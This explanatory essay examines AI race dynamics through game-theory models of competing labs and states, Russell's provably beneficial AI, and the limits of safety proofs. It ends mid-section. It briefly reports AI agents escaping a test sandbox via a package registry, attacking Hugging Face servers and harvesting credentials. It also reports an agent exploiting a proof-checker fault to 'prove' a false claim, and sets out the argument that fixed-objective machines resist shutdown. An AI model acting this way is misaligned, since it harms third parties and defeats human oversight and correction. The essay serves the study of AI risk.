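# AI race dynamics, catastrophic risk and provably beneficial AI

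## The race argument, the proposed answer and what a proof is

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to train the most capable AI systems, in which each hurries because a rival may get there first. According to the race argument, this pressure leads developers to accept more danger than any of them would choose alone, which makes a catastrophe more likely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked for more than a decade on one answer, which is to build machines that can be proved, under stated assumptions, to leave people better off. He calls such machines provably beneficial. The Future of Life Institute reported that the Open Philanthropy Project gave more than $5.5 million for a Berkeley research centre to pursue the idea. Other researchers have since tried to prove narrower properties of AI systems and the software around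 them.

In this debate, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of human extinction, mass death or permanent loss of human control over AI. Official definitions of loss of control differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets that definition beside the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That loss could be temporary. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, address the disagreement by grading cases on how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some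 harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

One incident may already belong on the lower part of that scale. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model got out of an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They ran code on dozens of its production servers and harvested credentials. This was nowhere near strict loss of control. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, had judged that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible, and the incident makes that judgement look outdated. Loss of control could also happen without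 an escape, because people could decide to release highly autonomous systems, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out, and a race bears directly on such decisions.

### Two firms and a shared disaster

Suppose two firms each choose between careful and fast development. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to the firms, with Firm A's value first.

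| | Firm B careful | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore get 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful. "Both fast" is the only Nash equilibrium here, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call a table of this shape a prisoner's dilemma.

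Whether AI development has this shape is an empirical question. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that it may. Safety work takes time and money, and if coming first is worth much more than coming second, a firm that cuts safety to gain speed pushes its rivals to do the same. They acknowledge that the advantage of coming first is an assumption. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some markets they do better as a result. Drug companies gain a great deal from being early but do not race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the seller. The 4 in the table therefore depends on the rules as well as on the technology.

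The table also leaves out the possibility of a disaster, which, unlike a lost market, would hurt both firms, whoever caused it. Suppose each firm that goes fast has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster, and that a disaster reduces both firms' payoffs to zero. A lone fast firm then expects 4(1 − *p*), its careful rival expects 1 − *p*, and two fast firms expect 2(1 − *p*)² each.

| *p* | Rival careful: go fast / be careful | Rival fast: go fast / be careful | Nash equilibrium |
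|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.20 / 3.00 | 1.28 / 0.80 | both fast |
| 0.4 | 2.40 / 3.00 | 0.72 / 0.60 | both fast or both careful |
| 0.6 | 1.60 / 3.00 | 0.32 / 0.40 | both careful |

At *p* = 0.2 both firms still go fast, though each knows that the combined chance of ruin is 36%. At 0.4 there are two equilibria, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Only above 0.5 is fear of the disaster enough by itself to make both go slowly. So a shared danger can stop a race, but only if it is large and the firms believe in it. They also have to agree on its size, which in practice they may not. Askell and colleagues list high shared losses as one of five things that make cooperation easier. The others are trust, a large shared gain, little to lose from cooperating if the other side doesn't, and little to gain from not cooperating if the other side does.

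The arithmetic includes only the two firms' gains and losses. A firm can lose at most what it has, so a disaster that kills a large part of humanity counts in its calculation as roughly the same loss as bankruptcy. People who disagree about racing often disagree about which row of the second table describes their situation. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) maintains that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China, which cannot be true in a prisoner's dilemma that the two states play only once.

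Real people do not follow such tables exactly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play two-player races of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players often chose unsafe development even in the 90% group, at a rate not significantly different from that in the 60% group. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's unsafe choice in the previous round, and players who had fallen behind were also more inclined to take risks.

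That fits the race argument, with two reservations. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis, after their preregistered hypotheses failed, and a setback wiped out only the risk-taker's own winnings. The payoffs also differ from those in the first table. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) lists per-round earnings of 1.0 each for two safe players and 2.0 each for two unsafe players, so both did better by being unsafe until a setback occurred. The experiment is evidence about competitive pressure, but it provides little evidence about whether people would gamble with everyone's survival.

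### Russell's objection to the standard model

Russell objects to how the field defines its goal. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people write down an objective and the machine finds the actions most likely to achieve it. For example, a route planner minimises travel time, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, maximises a numerical reward. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that outside games and laboratories we are very unlikely to state what we want completely and correctly, and that a more capable machine will pursue a misstated objective more effectively.

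His usual illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. The modern version in Russell's 2024 talk *AI* is a machine that is given the objective of preventing climate change and removes humans because they cause it. The machine needs neither malice nor consciousness to do this. Staying switched on and acquiring more resources are useful for almost any objective. As Russell puts it in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with a fixed objective therefore has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it.

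He also gives an everyday example. Social media recommendation algorithms are designed to maximise clicks, and they can do so by making users more predictable as well as by serving their tastes. This illustrates the mechanism well, but the support he cites is a magazine article he co-wrote.

Language models fit the standard model less well because their basic training is to imitate human text. Russell acknowledged this in the 2024 talk but thought it made matters worse, because a system that imitates people who pursue goals is likely to pick up those goals and pursue them itself. More recent training uses explicit objectives again. *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels's account of a conversation with Russell from July 2026, describes reasoning models that train on "verified rewards" and do whatever is necessary to reach the objective.

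Russell's replacement rests on three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

- The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences.
- It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
- Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

The proposal depends mainly on the machine's uncertainty about its objective, which gives it a reason to ask before acting and to accept correction. If a person reaches for the off switch, an uncertain machine can infer that it was probably about to do something people do not want, whereas a machine sure of its objective would treat the person as an obstacle. The machine learns what people want from their behaviour, which includes commands, requests, choices and even inaction. This evidence can mislead. For example, a machine that assumes people are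 perfectly rational would conclude that a chess player who blunders wanted to lose.

The word "provably" becomes relevant when the principles are turned into mathematics. Russell's plan, as described in the slides, is to define a formal problem, assume that the machine solves it arbitrarily well, prove that the human is better off with the machine, and then gradually move the formal problem towards reality. His formal problem is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the person's goal but only the person knows what it is. Russell says the central result holds "under certain assumptions" about what the machine initially believes.

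### What a proof establishes

That qualification applies to every proof. A proof shows what follows from assumptions about a mathematical model. Within that model, it covers every case, which no amount of testing can do.

Engineers could test a lift ten thousand times and still miss the one sequence of button presses that makes it move with its doors open. A proof can rule out every such sequence. It uses a condition such as "if the motor is running, the doors are locked" and shows that the condition holds when the lift starts up, that no single step of the control program can break it, and that the lift cannot move with open doors while it holds. Kang and Kim describe this as the usual form of a safety proof for software. They also explain that a particular program can be proved safe even though Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it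 will ever do some particular thing. People who want such proofs design their programs to make them possible.

But the proof is about the control program and a description of the lift. If a worn sensor reports "locked" when the door is ajar, the theorem remains true and someone falls down the shaft. Guarantees of this kind are only as good as the model, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) warns its readers at the outset. Four questions bring out how much a given claim of proof is worth:

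- Which system does it cover? For the lift, the control program, but neither the sensor nor the cable.
- Which property does it establish? The lift never moves with open doors. It may still get stuck between floors.
- On which assumptions? The sensor reports the truth, and nothing else can start the motor.
- How does anyone check those assumptions against the world? Here, by inspecting the sensor and the wiring, at intervals, for as long as the lift is in use.

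The property to be proved is harder to write down for AI than for a lift. Russell concedes that "safe" is too general a word to prove anything about, and he would start with acts that are plainly out of bounds, such as a system copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. A safety proof also depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Kang and Kim name four that the proof cannot itself establish: the program that checks the proof works correctly, the underlying mathematics is consistent, the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by it, and the model used in the proof matches the system in use. The first is already a practical concern. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, repaired several faults that AI systems had helped to find, and an OpenAI agent had exploited one of them to "prove" a false statement.

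The Hugging Face breach shows how a deployed system can differ from the model of it. The test environment was supposed to block every way out, and OpenAI had tested it. The agents left through the package registry, a component with limited internet access from which programs fetch other software. A proof that every *listed* exit was shut would have been correct but would not have stopped them.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described formal verification, which proves that a system meets a precise specification, as a 100% guarantee if its assumptions hold. It also judged that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave.

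### Time and trust

The race first affects the search for proof by limiting the time available for it. In the conversation that Gardels reports, Russell distinguishes the moment when people lose control of AI from an earlier, less visible one, when the time left before that loss becomes shorter than the time needed to prevent it. He says most of the people he talks to think the earlier moment has passed. That is hearsay, but the mechanism he describes is the one in the first table. Staff at the companies tell him that they do not know how to solve the control problem and are not really working on it, because they have to release the next version before a competitor does.

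A proof could help rivals trust each other. In the middle row of the second table, a firm that expects its rival to be careful will be careful too, but it has only the rival's word. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical, and a competitor or a foreign government can do it without trusting the developer. Russell would go further and build the check into computer chips, which would run only software that came with a valid proof of safety, so no certifying authority would have to vouch for the developer.

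A proof would remove only part of the need for trust. A rival could check the proof remotely, but it would need inspectors or tamper-proof hardware to confirm that the other side's data centre runs the system in the proof and that the proof's assumptions hold there. Developers could also still gain by skipping the proof. Russell is "less sanguine" about enforcing standards than about agreeing on them, and he points to the world's poor record against malicious software. In his view, the companies have chosen a kind of technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements, so requiring proof would force the leading developers to change how they build their systems.

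## The 2013 race model: how rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which some teams are more capable than others and each team chooses how careful to be. The two-firm table is simpler, because both firms are equally good at building AI and can choose only careful or fast development.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to them, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't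 mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

µ determines how much a team can gain by skipping safety precautions. Dropping all of them adds 1 to the team's score, which seldom makes up for a lack of capability if µ is 10 but nearly always does if µ is 0.1.

Enmity, *e*, is how much worse losing is than winning, divided by how much worse a disaster is than winning. If a disaster would be ten times as great a loss as a rival's victory, *e* is 0.1. Even bitter rivals can therefore have low enmity in this sense if they dread a disaster enough.

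### How much safety teams choose

Suppose first that no team knows any capabilities, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find the Nash equilibrium, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
2. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own. That is worth *e* if the AI works, which happens with probability *s*, so the expected gain is *es*ε/µ.
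3. In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *es*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*). Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take every precaution once µ reaches *en*. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, each chooses *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team would double its expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5, if they could agree on full safety.

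Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The same trade-off gives *s* = *c*/*k*, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, again with a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks. The most capable team still wins, so the danger arises when even that team is weak.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.4 results in safety of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster, and an exact tie results in zero safety.

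Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | *c*/*k* | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if µ < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Every capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/((*n* + 1)*e*) if µ < *e*; otherwise add (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/((*n* + 1)*e*µⁿ) |

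Two examples with two teams show how the formulas behave.

| | Nothing known | Own capability known | Every capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row *k* is 2, so the middle figure is 2²/(3 × 2²) = 1/3 and the right-hand figure is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. In the bottom row *k* is 1.5, so the middle figure is 1 − 2/4.5 = 5/9. Nobody has measured µ or *e* for AI, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

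The left-hand column shows the paper's most surprising result, that teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that spreading true information does harm. They thought this ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

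The ranking of the other two columns differs between the rows. Halving both *e* and µ leaves the public-information risk unchanged, because that risk depends only on their ratio. Lower enmity helps less when capabilities are private. Even a team with fairly low enmity has a reason not to add precautions, because it would then lose to some weaker rivals, who are less careful. With two teams and µ = 1, the private-information risk falls towards 33%, not zero, as enmity approaches zero.

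Lower enmity still reduces risk in all three cases, and so does a higher µ. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage.

### The number of rivals

In the 2013 model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With *e* = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% when teams have no information, and from 42% to 67% when they have full information. In the first case, each team wins less often, so it has less to lose by being unsafe. In the second, the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race.

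When capabilities are private, adding teams can lower the risk. At *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if µ = 1, but lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3% if µ = 5. Only weak teams take risks at µ = 5, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, argues that two rivals are the worst case more generally. In his model, every player ends up with a product, and looser restrictions make it stronger but more dangerous. A catastrophe happens if any player goes past a threshold, which is the same for everyone but unknown. The risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions, so any stricter player can relax to that level and improve its chance of winning without adding danger. All players therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, however much they differ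 in their fear of catastrophe. The most reckless player sets the level, because it has the most to gain from going further.

In his worked example, the most reckless player values winning at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is about 7% if being 10% less restricted than a single rival gives a player odds of winning of about 4 to 3, and about 42% if the same advantage gives odds of about 17 to 1. With five players instead of two, the 42% falls to 32%, because a small advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one. These figures are for the safest equilibrium, but complete recklessness by every player is always an equilibrium too.

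Polborn also co-wrote a model with the opposite result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, firms race even though each expects to be worse off if AGI arrives. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

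The critical number also matters for policies that limit computing power or other resources. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, they can use extra resources to increase both safety and speed.

The two papers reach different conclusions about how the number of competitors affects risk, mainly because they assume different sources of danger. In Polborn's model, firms share a single threshold, so a second firm that goes as far as the first adds no risk. That seems a poor description of AI, since developers train different systems with different faults, and each system is another chance for something to go wrong. A shared threshold fits better if every developer uses nearly the same methods and would run into the same unsolved problem.

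Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that extra labs make each lab race harder, assuming that the industry's total danger at a given research effort does not depend on the number of labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to safety, its competitors slow down too. But in Gan's model the competitors slow only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

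### When the better team can lose

The team with the higher score always wins in the 2013 model, however small its lead. Research is less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled a race between two states in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. A state with a lead of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 62% when it is 5 and 88% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, their model approaches the 2013 one.

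Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is more likely to pay off. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. At lower decisiveness, luck matters more, so evenly matched states that can see each other's capabilities gain little by cutting corners. A state that can see it is far behind stops trying to catch up, but when capabilities are private, it never finds out and goes on taking risks.

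Even at the 2013 extreme, the original formulas give about 49% in both cases for these values of µ and *e*. The warning against sharing information about capabilities is therefore weaker than it first appears. It applies best to a close, bitter and predictable race, such as one where the next system is a larger version of the last. Complete ignorance is still safer than private knowledge at every level of decisiveness, but a developer can hardly avoid knowing its own capability.

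Emery-Xu and colleagues support the model with historical cases. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The United States then spent heavily on the bomb and tested one in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the idea that a more decisive race is less safe, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen too.

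The missile race of the 1950s is better evidence about the effect of information. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate and believable information might have prevented some of this build-up. But the case concerns how many missiles each side built, not how safely it built them.

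Telling rivals how capable you are is also different from giving them the capability. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its findings immediately, so the labs are permanently tied. In the 2013 model with public information, a tie would mean no safety at all, because a lab can get ahead by cutting safety. Gan's labs cannot get ahead by any means, so they slow down to the pace they would choose together. Real releases are late and incomplete, as Gan acknowledges, so they would have a weaker effect.

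### Disasters caused by the loser

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. But a developer that comes second may also have a dangerous system, or may have run dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. Risk rises as the loser's weight increases, because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and because the loser tends to be weaker and less careful.

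The effect can be large. In the example with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, two ignorant teams take every precaution and the risk is 0%. If both teams' safety counts equally, the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues gives *s* = 0.5 and a 50% risk, even if the team with the higher score still always wins. The zero in the left-hand column therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a losing team is harmless.

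### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

A team in the 2013 model can become safer only by lowering its score. In practice, learning more about a technology can make it both more powerful and safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy without risk.

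Here a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and even basic technology has a fair chance of winning, the state that is behind, the laggard, deploys the best it has, at considerable risk. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger falls. If enmity is moderate, or the basic technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. Helping a laggard can therefore reduce or increase the danger. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how desperate the laggard is.

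A partial improvement in safety can also increase the total risk, if danger was the only thing keeping rivals from deploying the technology. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful available version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it. Above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while the gap between them lasts. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% would thus lead both to deploy. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that safety research is harmful. Every improvement reduces the risk where states would deploy anyway, as they are more likely to when enmity is high.

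### One choice, made once

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace the sliding scale of safety with a single decision. Each of two states either races to build superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses development to make it as safe as possible. Depending on the values of the prize and the catastrophe, both states race, both pause, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. For some values, joint racing and joint pausing are both stable, as in the middle row of the earlier table with *p* = 0.4. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if its fear of losing control of AI is strong enough.

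The 2013 model can already represent a catastrophe far worse than losing, as low enmity, although they present this as an addition to the model. The new outcomes seem to come mainly from the all-or-nothing choice, which prevents a state from cutting its safety a little in the hope of getting ahead. A real moratorium would leave room for small violations, such as a training run somewhat larger than the rules allow, and the 2013 model better describes the temptation to commit them.

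In both models, the players choose simultaneously and only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe a gradual process in which each team lowers its safety slightly in response to the others, but they calculate only the end point. Fernández Domingos and Han ran repeated races. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who began with unsafe development also tended to continue with it.

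This looks like the gradual decline that Armstrong and colleagues describe, although the data cannot show that one player's move caused the next. Players were also more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had been safe. A model with a single move cannot represent that response. To show when rivals would keep each other careful, a model must let firms slow down and speed up again, as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) does.

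## Models in which rivals can pause: when a shared danger slows the race

In the earlier table with a shared disaster, each firm chose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, models two firms that can change speed at any moment and so can respond to each other.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The further the leading firm is above the threshold, the higher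 the hazard rate can be. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm's profit grows at α times its own speed and shrinks at β times its rival's speed. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance at the same speed. Pacing means slowing down so that safety can keep up, which for two firms at the threshold means moving at exactly speed *g*.

### When pacing pays

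Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. Without the hazard, a profit stream that starts at 1 and grows at rate *G* is worth 1/(*r* − *G*) to a firm that discounts the future at rate *r*. A constant hazard works like extra discounting, because the firm receives each year's profit only if no disaster has happened by then.

1. If both pace, profits grow at *g*(α − β) with no hazard, so each firm's stream is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).
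2. If both race, profits grow at α − β but face the hazard λ, so the stream is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).
3. Pacing is worth at least as much if *r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing, and λ is the danger they avoid. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2 a year, the cutoff is a hazard of 10% a year, or a 39% chance of disaster within five years. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same condition applies to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising one does.

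Pacing cannot last below the cutoff because a firm that races gets at least the value of both racing, whatever its rival does, and it will not settle for less. Above the cutoff, pacing can last because each firm sees the other's speed immediately. A firm that speeds up can expect its rival to match it at once, leaving it with no lead, so it is choosing between both pacing and both racing.

But racing can also be an equilibrium above the cutoff. Suppose a firm has a small lead over a rival that will race whatever happens. If the firm slows to speed *g*, it removes the danger until the rival catches up but gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. It will keep racing if the hazard is no higher than this loss. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, this second cutoff is 25% a year. The table also uses a discount rate of 30% a year, which affects the values but neither cutoff.

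| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 6.7 | racing only |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | racing or pacing |
| 30% | 5.0 | 2.5 | pacing; always racing no longer is |

In the middle row, both firms would rather pace, but neither can make that happen alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and its rival never does, compared with 0.3448 if it races. That loss of only 1.5% is enough to discourage the firm from slowing down.

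Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms have less growth to give up. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs in the example, to 5% and 12.5%. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

### A late start and a hidden lead

If firms pause when they are already above the threshold, the hazard continues until safety catches up, and their profits do not grow in the meantime. In the example with a 15% hazard, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about a year, which means they could be at most half a year of full-speed development above the threshold. If they were further above it, they would keep racing, even though they would have paced had they started at the threshold. With a 30% hazard,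 they would wait up to 2.3 years for safety to catch up.

This is a serious limitation in practice because nobody knows where the threshold is. In this model, a developer who believes safety is too far behind to catch up has a reason to keep racing.

Cooperation between firms is not always safe either. At a 15% hazard, the example meets Fudenberg and Koh's conditions for an arrangement that earns both firms more than pacing does. The firms take turns at risky development, each holding back while the other profits. The model includes only the firms' own profits, so an agreement that benefits both can expose everyone else to more danger than pacing would.

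Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. AI firms often have internal systems more capable than anything they have released. In an extension of the model, firms deploy each system after a fixed lag. Until then, the rival cannot see the system, and it produces no profit or danger. A firm that breaks the agreed pace can therefore race unseen for the whole lag. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing, it can no longer close the other firm's lead.

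Pacing can survive a longer lag when the hazard is higher. With the numbers used above, the longest lag it survives is about four months at a hazard of 11% a year, 1.8 years at 15% and 4.6 years at 20%. At 25% or more, pacing survives any lag, because a firm would rather stay at the threshold even if its rival cheated. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to justify pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators stationed inside the firms, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag by tracking internal progress.

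The assumption that undeployed systems are harmless is too optimistic, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### When the size of the disaster cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that fear of a shared disaster does not slow the race, however terrible the disaster would be. The paper, first posted in December 2025, models two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy takes all or most of the prize if the system does what its makers intend, but both states suffer the same disaster if it does not.

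Suppose the prize is worth 20 and goes entirely to the winner, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of working as intended, and a disaster would cost each state 100.

- A state that deploys first expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14.
- A state that lets its rival deploy first expects −0.2 × 100 = −20.

Deploying first is better by 6. If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000 instead, the two figures would be −194 and −200, and deploying first would still be better by 6, because the loss from the disaster appears in both figures and cancels out.

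With these numbers, a state wants to be first whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where a rational state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse disaster widens the region. If the disaster causes a loss of 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 262.5, while the lower one stays at 12.5.

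Fear of a disaster can even speed up the race if a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts the rival's chance of success at 70%. Letting the rival go first is now worth −30, so deploying first is better by 16. If a disaster has a payoff of −1,000, deploying first is better by 106. So when each state trusts its own system more than the other's, the states that most fear a disaster have the strongest reason to hurry.

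All this depends on what happens if a state waits. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would wait too, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −20, and deploying, which is worth −14, would be a mistake. The size of the disaster would then matter again. Tan makes a comparison with nuclear weapons, where a state that refrains from a first strike preserves the peace, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. He defends the assumption that an AI rival would deploy anyway by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side must take the other's acceleration as given.

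The same cancellation occurs in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If two firms are level and one is certain to race, the other cannot reduce the hazard by slowing down, so the hazard doesn't affect its decision. But firms in this model can also respond to each other, so one can make its restraint conditional on the other's. The two models differ on whether a rival would notice restraint and return it in time, which does not depend on how severe the disaster would be. Rivals have many chances to respond during a long series of training runs and releases, but none if a single launch settles everything.

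Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a disaster could slow the race if it convinced both firms that the hazard was above the cutoff.

Tan's remedies instead change what a state gains by going first. One makes developers post a large sum in advance, which they forfeit if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. Only the state that deploys would bear this cost, so it would not cancel out. To protect both states' interests fully, the sum would have to be twice the damage from the catastrophe, which he concedes is impossible. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive at least 40% of it for the winner to have a reason to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two states together. If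 the damage were 1,000, the loser would need 49%.

### How much faster competing labs go

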